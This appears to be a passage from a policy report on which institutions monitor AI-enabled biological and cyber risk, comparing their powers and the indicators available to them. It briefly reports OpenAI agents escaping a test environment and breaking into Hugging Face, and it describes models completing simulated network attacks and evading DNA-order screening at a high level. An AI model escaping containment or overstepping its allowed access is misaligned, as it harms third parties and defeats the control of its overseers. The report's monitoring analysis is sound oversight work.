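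So a third party's objection can keep the institute from seeing a model even when the institute has good relations with the developer. The public may not hear of it. In a January parliamentary answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan declined to give a "running commentary" on which models were being tested. Unless the institute publishes a list of the models it did not see, readers could easily take its silence about a model as reassurance.

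New UK laws may give monitoring bodies incident reports sooner than access to unreleased models. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office promised in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) to consider how operators of essential services and others could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that the plans contained "no obligation on AI developers", according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. A week later, the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on learning from AI-related cyber incidents. Further legislation and a consultation with industry still have to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. None of these proposals would require developers to hand over unreleased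 models.

The AI Security Institute's greatest strength may be the people it can reach. It briefs the British and American governments, national security partners and sister institutes abroad, and has direct access to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham. In late November it wrote to him that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, though it said it was highly uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he cited the letter before a parliamentary committee on 30 November. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he had the institute publish the letter, announced a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries. For a government with no testers of its own, that offer could be the quickest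 way to get an informed opinion on a new model. The institute had made agreements with Germany and Australia earlier in the year.

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has enforcement powers that the British institute lacks. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. The Commission's main powers, listed in Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), are to evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of €600 million.

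The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. Applying this threshold requires no test of a particular ability, so, unlike the American cyber benchmark, the act also covers large models that are strong only in biology. A smaller model could become dangerous without reaching the threshold, but the Commission can itself designate such a model as having systemic risk.

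The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the act, names four systemic risks, which Chin lists as cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Nuclear risk here means that a model might help someone acquire or use a weapon. It does not cover armed forces' use of AI in their own warning and command systems, because the act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

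Developers that sign the code send the office a report on each model with systemic risk, including their own assessment of the dangers. The office has to take a further step to examine the model itself. So far it has mostly asked questions. On 24 August it sent providers its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the requests covered monitoring after release and the use of outside experts to test models.

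In November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about control incidents. Virkkunen said that the companies had been reporting incidents, but that the Commission did not know how many there had been in total or which had happened in Europe. The Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing, which a right to question them cannot fix.

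Lawyers also disagree about whether the act covers the incidents that prompted the questions. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the act generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, and that experts therefore doubt it applies. A Commission official said it can apply if a model breaks out and affects the EU market. If the experts are right, the office has the least authority before release, when early warning would be most valuable.

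The office is also limited by its staff. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Even if all 36 were technical specialists, the British institute would have almost three times as many. The office can draw on a Scientific Panel of independent experts, who may send it a formal alert when they suspect that a model poses a systemic risk. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that on 16 November the office presented an overview of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Advisory Forum, which brings together companies and civil society groups. Such briefings help members follow the trend, but confidentiality rules protect the company documents behind them.

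### China's framework and its safety bodies

China's official list of AI dangers is broader than the British one. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee first issued in 2024, separates risks inherent in the technology from risks in its use. Chin lists the risks in use as cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical. A second version, issued in September 2025, warns that AI could spread the knowledge needed for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The framework therefore names biological, cyber and nuclear risks, although its nuclear entry, like the EU's, covers building weapons and not the use of AI by existing nuclear forces. The framework is guidance that companies have no legal duty to follow.

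Under China's binding measures of 2023, companies must complete a security assessment before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion, and regulators can require them to explain their training data and algorithms. This gives the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, more legal power over models before public release than British or EU authorities have. But *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that the measures focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights more than on testing for unexpected abilities. A model could pass the assessment because it handles political questions as the regulator wishes, even if nobody has tested its abilities in virology.

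China presents the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, as its counterpart to foreign safety institutes. It is a network of existing universities and research centres, and has no known power to make developers hand over a model. Some Chinese institutions do test for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025, for example, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published test results on cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks. A foreign agency can use such papers, but cannot assume that the Chinese regulator has seen the same evidence or would act on it.

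### International bodies with a mandate in one domain

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can inspect nuclear material and records that no AI tester can see. In states that have renounced nuclear weapons, its inspectors check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to make them. They count the material, install cameras and compare records with what they find. Many states have also accepted a protocol that gives inspectors wider access. The agency calls this system "safeguards", a term unrelated to the safeguards on AI models. Its director general reports to a board of 35 states, which can refer a violation to the UN Security Council.

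The IAEA directly monitors fissile material, which no AI model can supply. If a model helped a government design a secret enrichment plant, inspectors might detect the plant without learning about the model. The agency's work on AI has mostly concerned subjects other than this kind of help. It has studied using machine learning to help review surveillance footage, and in December 2025 it held a symposium in Vienna on AI and nuclear energy.

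The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five states it recognizes as nuclear powers to accept inspections. They have voluntarily opened some civilian facilities to inspectors, and the IAEA has separate agreements covering particular sites in India, Pakistan and Israel. None of these arrangements lets an inspector examine warheads or NC3, the people and systems that warn, command and control nuclear forces. If a nuclear power used AI to interpret missile warnings, the IAEA could not require it to disclose how.

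The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectorate. Negotiations on a system of inspections collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. In 2006 the convention's members created an Implementation Support Unit in Geneva with three staff, and in 2022 they agreed to add one more. The unit organizes meetings and collects the yearly declarations in which states describe their high-security laboratories, defence programmes and unusual outbreaks. Many states file no declaration, and the unit has no authority to check the ones it receives.

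A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where five states have a veto. The UN secretary-general can also send experts to investigate an alleged use of biological weapons. These investigations happen after an attack, and the experts come from a list rather than a standing team. On AI, the convention's Implementation Support Unit has supported meetings where states discussed scientific developments. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would pioneer an AI system to verify the convention. Such a system could compare declarations with scientific papers and trade records, but it would not give anyone the right to enter a laboratory.

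The World Health Organization (WHO) has no role in enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention, but it would probably learn of an attack's effects before the convention's support unit did. The International Health Regulations require states to notify WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event may be a health emergency of international concern, whether the event is a natural outbreak, an accident or an attack. WHO can also ask a government to confirm unverified press reports. It uses machine learning to search public sources for signs of outbreaks. In 2024 it published guidance on the ethics of using large general-purpose models in health care.

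The regulations give WHO no power to enter a country without its consent, conduct a police-style investigation into who caused an outbreak, or question an AI company. The United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based, left WHO in January 2026, which also weakened WHO's position there.

Chemical weapons lie outside the three domains, but the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is a useful comparison. It routinely inspects declared chemical plants. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, although none has ever done so. The OPCW's remit overlaps with biology because the chemical treaty also controls the toxins ricin and saxitoxin. The OPCW has done more on AI than the biological convention's unit could. It helped hold a conference on AI in Morocco in 2024, and its scientific advisers then formed a working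 group on the subject. Its inspectors have the right to inspect chemicals and the places that make them, but not an AI model that explains chemistry or the records of what its users asked.

### Assessments that rely on public evidence

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to a joint public assessment of what general-purpose AI can do. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. Experts from 30 countries contributed to the first edition, which Britain coordinated and which appeared in January 2025. The second edition followed in February 2026. The report reviews research and company documents that are already public, and covers both biological and cyber misuse. Its writers have no power to obtain AI models or classified files.

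A government with no experts of its own can learn from the report where scientists agree and how strong the evidence is. The report is much less useful for deciding what to do about a particular release. The second edition could not cover GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, because the model came out nine months later. The report's editors have issued shorter updates between editions, which reduces the delay, but they still have to wait for others to publish.

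The UN General Assembly created a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and must produce a yearly summary of existing research that informs policy without prescribing it. They present the summary to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all UN members. The panel therefore has a wider audience than any safety institute, including many states outside the institutes' network. Its mandate covers only non-military matters, so it can discuss criminal misuse of AI models but not the use of AI in nuclear command.

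### Coverage and gaps

| Body | Domains | Legal powers | Access to models | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Biological, cyber | None over developers | Voluntary, often before release | Detailed on cyber, less so on biology |
| EU AI Office | Biological, cyber, help with nuclear weapons | Demand information, evaluate, restrict, fine | Can demand it; authority before release disputed | General updates; company reports confidential |
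| China's internet regulator | All three named in guidance; content comes first in practice | Security assessment before public launch | Through that assessment | Rules and lists of registered services |
| IAEA | Nuclear material | Inspections under agreements with states | None | Yearly conclusions; inspection data confidential |
| Biological Weapons Convention support unit | Biological | None | None | Declarations that states agree to release |
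| WHO | Disease of any origin | States must notify it of emergencies | None | Outbreak notices, guidance |
| OPCW | Chemicals, two toxins | Inspections | None | Reports, scientific advice |
| International AI Safety Report | Biological, cyber | None | None | Full report, with updates |
| UN scientific panel | Open, except military uses | None | None | Yearly summary |

Six of the nine bodies have no access to models, but not all six should get it. The four-person staff in Geneva could do little with an unreleased model, and a body that answers to almost every government in the world would have trouble keeping one secret. The conclusions of a test would be more useful to WHO and the IAEA than the model itself. If WHO knew that testers had found a marked rise in what novices could do with a certain class of pathogen, its staff could examine unusual reports of that disease more closely. No rule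 requires the British institute or the AI Office to share such conclusions with WHO or the IAEA.

A more serious gap concerns the legal right to test a dangerous model before its release. Britain has the testers but no such right, the EU's right is in dispute, and China uses its right mainly for other purposes. The British government could create the right with a short statute, but enforcing it would be harder against an American company that Washington had told to wait. A law could at least require the institute to publish, after a delay, the names of the major models it could not test.

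NC3 has no row in the table because none of these bodies has a mandate to examine it. The IAEA deals with nuclear material, the EU exempts defence, the UN panel cannot examine military matters, and the British institute does not list nuclear risk among its areas. Any evidence about AI in nuclear command has to come from the nine nuclear-armed states, their allies or independent researchers. A monitor that relied on the existing institutions would get regular information on cyber risk, some on biology and almost none on the systems most likely to matter in a nuclear crisis.

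## Indicators for biological risk

Because deliberate biological attacks are rare, a biosecurity office depends mainly on leading indicators. The table lists six candidate indicators, from the earliest signal to the latest.

| Indicator | What it measures | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Virology and laboratory tests | What a model knows or can do on a computer | Developers, safety institutes, independent evaluators |
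| Controlled trials with novices | How much more people achieve with a model | The researchers who run the trials |
| Ratings of biological design tools | How dangerous and how available specialised software is | Research institutes |
| Attempted misuse | Suspicious requests and accounts | AI companies |
| DNA orders | Attempts to buy dangerous genetic sequences | Synthesis firms |
| Disease surveillance | Illness and pathogens in the population | Hospitals, laboratories, health departments |

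### Scores on virology and laboratory tests

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, created the Virology Capabilities Test to assess whether a model can work out why a laboratory procedure has failed, a skill virologists learn mostly from experience. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work, and 322 remained after review, editing and trials on non-experts. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts in direct comparisons, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*.

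Scores have kept rising since o3. SecureBio now runs a public dashboard that covers more than three years of models from nine companies, so an office without its own testers can follow the trend.

A model that exceeds the expert score has outperformed specialists who were working alone under a time limit, so the score is not a direct comparison with experts in a real laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult colleagues. In a laboratory, a virologist would ask a colleague or repeat the experiment.

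Refusals distort the scores too. One unreleased model that SecureBio tested got the highest virology score so far. On two other biology tests, two older models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions but did better than the unreleased model on those they answered. Suppose a model refuses 60 questions out of 100 and gets 30 of the other 40 right. Its raw score is 30%, but its score on the questions it answered is 75%. The raw score is closer to what an ordinary user would get, and the score on answered questions is a better guide to what an attacker could get by defeating the safeguards. An office should record both, because a developer that makes its model refuse less often can raise the raw score without making the model more capable.

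Newer tests have models carry out tasks with software tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the field, describes one such test, ABC-Bench. Every AI agent did better than the median expert at designing DNA fragments, getting past the screening of DNA orders and programming laboratory robots. In three follow-up experiments, a robot running scripts from an OpenAI model assembled DNA correctly. This weakens a common reassurance about test scores, that a model cannot do physical laboratory work, at least for someone with access to an automated laboratory.

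### Controlled trials with novices

A trial with a comparison group measures uplift directly. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists seven companies, and only Anthropic had reported such a trial by July 2025. Anthropic's trial gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, so it tested planning rather than laboratory skill.

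Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of laboratory skill. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked without guidance in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups attempted five tasks that together served as a proxy for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

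The main measure, registered in advance, was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), an uplift of −1.4 percentage points. With so few successes, chance could easily account for the difference. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times.

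Other results were more favourable to the models. People who used them succeeded more often on four of the five tasks, although no single difference was statistically significant in the full group. The largest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without. The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the model group completed the step.

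Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a "typical" task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any benefit at about 86%. The claim that AI made novices about 1.4 times as successful comes from this estimate. It is weaker evidence than the main result because the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, and because the researchers devised the analysis after the trial, when they had seen how few people finished.

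The trial does not show what 2026 models can do. Participants started with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only on day 28. They had four hours of training in how to use a model, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a photograph for it to examine. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, but newer systems might make these mistakes less often. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial also provides little evidence about AI agents that operate laboratory software, because participants had to do the work by hand.

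Success in the trial was in some ways easier than it would be for an attacker, because the organizers supplied the laboratory and materials and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. The success rates therefore do not measure a novice's chance of carrying out an attack. In both groups, participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

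The results were very different on computer tasks. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat the experts on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible. The study was smaller, and some participants had experience in testing AI models. But both trials used models of the same generation, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, so better models cannot explain the difference. AI probably helped much more with computer tasks than with laboratory work.

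Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis which argues that researchers have overstated the difficulty of practical laboratory skills, and which reports that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live human virus. A novice needs accurate guidance to succeed, but may still fail with it. Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would show how much of the gap between accurate guidance and success remains.

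### Developers' threshold decisions

Companies can't wait for an eight-week trial each time they release a model, so they use tests and expert judgement to decide whether it has crossed a threshold. In June 2026 Anthropic treated its Mythos 5 model as having reached "CB-1", its threshold for help with making known chemical or biological weapons, but judged that it had not reached "CB-2", which concerns new kinds of weapon. The company said the second judgement was much less clear than it had been for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. OpenAI made a similar decision under different rules when it rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" in biology.

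These decisions are consistent with the trial. Hong and colleagues measured the average effect of 2025 models on novices, while Anthropic was judging a stronger model used by people who might already have money, equipment and trained staff. A company may also treat a threshold as reached because it cannot rule out that the model has reached it, so the decision reflects the company's caution as well as the model's ability.

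The wording of a threshold can also affect whether a model crosses it. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objects that Anthropic narrowed the CB-2 threshold in 2026. A model used to meet it by being able to significantly help attackers, but now must be able to stand in for scarce, world-leading experts, which he considers strictly harder. Anthropic's policy calls the change a revision, while the document released with the model calls it a clarification. He has a point that matters for monitoring, because Anthropic's own statement about well-resourced attackers might have been enough for Mythos 5 to cross the threshold under the earlier wording.

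Anthropic has also moved away from simple yes-or-no decisions. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the safety document for Mythos Preview, describes a policy adopted in February 2026 that gives more weight to overall risk assessments and to regular reports on all the company's models. Such reports can contain more information than a yes-or-no label, but they are harder to compare over time. An office should therefore record each decision with the exact wording of the threshold on that date, and ask the company whether the model would have crossed the previous version of the threshold.

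### Ratings of biological design tools

AI can affect biological risk through chatbots and through specialised tools that scientists use to predict how a mutation will change a protein, or to design new proteins and genes. Many of these specialised tools need little computing power to train, so the EU's threshold for training compute can miss them.

RAND Europe, part of the American research organization RAND, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, created a Global Risk Index for AI biological tools. They found more than a thousand tools and examined 57 of the most advanced. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they rated 13 as Red, meaning high concern, and 15 as Amber, meaning in need of a follow-up assessment. The other 29, about half, needed no immediate action.

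Chan and colleagues report that the wider survey covered 1,107 tools from 76 countries, while Zakaria (2026), a RAND Europe researcher's presentation titled *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, gives 1,131 tools, also from 76 countries. The difference does not affect the ratings, which cover the same 57 tools.

The index's best-known finding is that 61.5% of the tools of highest concern (8 of 13) are fully open source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats this finding. With so few tools, the percentage is less precise than it sounds. Making one more Red tool fully open source would raise it by almost eight percentage points.

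The ratings combine what a tool can do with how mature and available it is. This makes sense for judging risk, since a dangerous tool that nobody can obtain is less of a problem. But a tool's rating can rise because its developer released it freely, even though its abilities haven't changed, so an office should ask for the two parts separately.

A rating also applies only to the version of the tool that the assessors examined. As a safeguard, the developers of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Chan and colleagues report that other researchers then trained it further on such viruses, which gave it a modest version of an ability the developers had tried to leave out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools, of which only 3% had any safeguards.

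Rating biological tools one at a time can miss what they do when combined with a general-purpose model. A tool that requires expertise raises less concern about misuse by novices, unless an AI agent can operate it for them. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents and found that they could complete the first steps of using such tools. It recommended further tests of whether agents can also use them for design. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, focuses on the same combination and largely excludes tools for quality control and other harmless analysis.

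Closed tools are the hardest to assess. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that some companies give outsiders no access to their latest models. This may prevent some misuse, but it also means governments know less about what the models can do.

RAND plans to replace the one-off index with an observatory that adds new tools as they appear. This would make it an indicator of change over time, provided the assessors apply the same criteria at each update. The public will see summaries, and trusted government users will see the details. RAND will use a language model to screen technical descriptions and help choose which tools experts examine first. Relying on these descriptions may be a weakness, since a tool could rank low if its developers say little about its dangerous uses.

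### Attempted misuse seen by AI companies

Test scores and ratings indicate what someone could do, but AI companies also have evidence of what people try to do, such as the requests their classifiers block and the accounts they close. Anthropic, for example, has said that it stopped research that could have led to biological weapons, but such a statement is hard to use without knowing how many cases there were and how far each had got.

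Most people who ask about pathogens are students, doctors and researchers. Suppose ten million people ask a model about biology, and ten of them intend harm. A classifier that flags 90% of the dangerous users and 0.1% of the others would flag nine dangerous users and about 10,000 harmless ones. If the number of dangerous users doubled, the total would rise by nine, too small a change to notice. The number of cases that a specialist has reviewed and confirmed is therefore a far better indicator than the number of flags.

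Companies also miss attempts. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. As research participants, they had no reason to hide, but their experience suggests that a count of blocked requests misses most of what people ask. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with any company, and someone who divides questions between several companies may look harmless to each.

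The number of blocked attempts also depends on which product is on sale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes one model released in two forms. Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it performing some tasks in biology, while Mythos 5.1 is the same model without them. A request that is blocked on Fable 5.1 might therefore go through on Mythos 5.1. An office should ask for figures by product and type of customer, and for the number of users, so that it can calculate a rate per user.

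### Suspicious orders at DNA synthesis firms

Turning a digital design into living material requires physical DNA. Most laboratories order it from specialist firms, many of which screen the orders and check who the customer is. Orders that fail these checks provide evidence at a later stage than chatbot conversations do, because the buyer is trying to obtain material and not just information, but they can still come well before any harm.

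Synthesis firms hold the data on orders, but each has reason to keep a suspicious order to itself because the firms compete with one another and owe their customers confidentiality. A buyer could also split an order among several firms so that none of them sees anything alarming. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, proposes a central screening system to detect such split orders in the United States. It also proposes licences for sensitive laboratory equipment, which would help cover laboratories that have their own synthesis machines and may not need to place orders.

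AI can make the count of suspicious orders misleading. Screening has relied largely on similarity to known threats, and Chan and colleagues warn that AI can redesign a harmful sequence until it no longer looks like the original. Zakaria cites Microsoft researchers who showed that such designs could pass firms' screening software, a finding that led to improved software. The count could stay flat while the danger grew, then jump after the software improved, even if no more people were trying to order harmful sequences.

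Test orders would help to separate changes in the number of attempts from changes in detection. If auditors placed 100 harmless but realistic test orders and the firms caught 80, the detection rate would be 80%. Forty confirmed suspicious orders in the same period would then suggest about 50 attempts. This estimate assumes that real buyers are as easy to catch as the auditors, which is optimistic, but a fall in the detection rate would still be a valuable warning. Governments would need to ask every firm for the same information: total orders, orders flagged, cases confirmed after review, and the version of the screening software.

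### Disease surveillance

In the United States, hospitals, laboratories and local health departments send illness data to national systems, including one that collects symptom reports from emergency departments. The Belfer Center wants these systems combined with genetic data and with wastewater and air monitoring, and wants more funding for monitoring in rural areas. Other countries could learn of a serious outbreak through the World Health Organization.

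Disease surveillance is the last of the six indicators to change and the least informative about AI. It can show that a disease is spreading, but natural outbreaks are common, and the first patients with an engineered disease could look much like other patients. Genetic analysis may later suggest that someone altered the pathogen, but it would not show whether they had used an AI model. Better monitoring also finds more outbreaks, so a rising count may be due to new equipment. Surveillance is still worth funding because early detection limits deaths whatever the cause of the outbreak.

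### Why the absence of an epidemic proves little

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. It rose to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants expected AI to surpass human performance on that test only after 2030, but SecureBio's results showed that it already had.

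A fivefold rise in risk would be extremely serious, but it would hardly show in the record. If the yearly chance is p and each year is independent, the chance of n years without an epidemic is (1 − p)ⁿ. For ten years this gives

0.997¹⁰ ≈ 0.97 and 0.985¹⁰ ≈ 0.86

Ten years without an epidemic would therefore be the likely outcome at either rate. An official who began the decade thinking the two rates equally likely could end it only 53% confident in the lower one. By the 3/n rule of thumb, it would take about 200 years without an epidemic to rule out a yearly chance of 1.5%. A single epidemic would be stronger evidence, since the chance of at least one in ten years is about 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher, but by then more than 100,000 people would have died.

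Forecasts partly fill this gap, but they depend on judgement. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses an explicit calculation. It assumes that AI raises the share of science graduates who could make a complex virus by ten percentage points and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. These figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. A critic can dispute that number or any other step in the calculation, which is harder with a forecaster's overall impression.

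*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues for the Forecasting Research Institute, compares 77 people's forecasts of the laboratory trial with its results. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI models as well. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists were furthest off, with forecasts of 30% and 40%. People with a strong forecasting record were the most accurate, but they also expected the models to help.

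After learning the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. That change is small compared with their disagreement. In the first survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. An office that reports only the median would give ministers a false impression of agreement.

The same survey includes a practical way to set a threshold. Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to estimate the outbreak risk if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. Their median estimate rose to 0.7%. The forecasters didn't expect such a result soon, and predicted that 7% of novices would succeed with AI in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. A government could fund the trial every year with the newest models and decide beforehand what it would do if the success rate with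 AI reached 25%, such as making DNA screening compulsory.

The size of the trial determines which changes it could detect. At the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, it would need fewer than 60 people in each group to detect a rise from 5% to 25%. To detect a rise from 5% to 10%, it would need more than 400 in each group, over five times as many as in 2025. A yearly trial of affordable size would detect a large jump but could miss a doubling. Recording how far each person gets, as Hong and colleagues did with their 22 steps, would make smaller changes easier to detect.

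## Indicators for cyber risk

Cyber agencies have far more data than biosecurity offices. Attacks happen every day, and software makers, security firms, police forces and insurers keep records of them. Cyber tests of AI models are also more realistic than biological ones. A written virology test can measure only what a model knows about laboratory work, but in a cyber test the model can try to break into a practice network, and evaluators can repeat the attempt ten times and count the successes.

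It is still unclear how much danger new models add, because most of the data covers either what models can do in tests or what damage attacks cause. Outsiders know much less about which attackers use which models, how often they fail, and whether they would have got in anyway. Opinions can differ widely, as they did over Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic considered the model so dangerous that it started an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests. The similar scores suggest that Mythos Preview was not unique, but they don't establish whether either model is dangerous.

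### The length of task a model can complete

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has the best-known series of cyber test results, and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains its method. AISI keeps a set of self-contained hacking problems and assigns each one the time a human expert would need to solve it. It timed experts on more than a third of the problems and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. Each model attempts the problems with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. From the results, AISI estimates the length of task at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes of expert time.

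AISI then fits a curve to the results of the best models at each date. If H₀ is the task length at the start and d is the doubling time in months, the length after t months is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

In November 2025 AISI estimated that d, the doubling time of task length, was 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before answering. Task length grows about 2.8-fold in a year at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

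The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. Other series give similar rates. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from the software tests of METR, a research nonprofit. The research firm Lyptus found a doubling time of 5.7 months for hacking tasks since 2024, and 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus used METR's method, so the agreement is not fully independent. It also reported the task length at which models succeed half the time, which is longer than the length at which they succeed 80% of the time, so an agency should not plot the two on one chart.

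The problems behind this series are becoming too easy to measure the most capable models. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the token limit. The test therefore cannot distinguish a model that can handle a 12-hour task from one that can handle a 100-hour task. AISI keeps the token limit low so that it can compare models over time, and says that this understates what they can do. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a task length.

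### Simulated attacks on whole networks

Real attackers have to combine many skills over hours or days, so AISI also builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack. One, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across four sections of a corporate network and around 20 machines, according to The Decoder. The model starts without login credentials and has to take data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Evaluators group the steps into nine milestones and allow up to 100 million tokens for each attempt (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

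Counting completed steps gives evaluators useful information even when no model finishes. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps, and Mythos Preview, the first model to finish, averaged 22. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which also solved "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial equipment.

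| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
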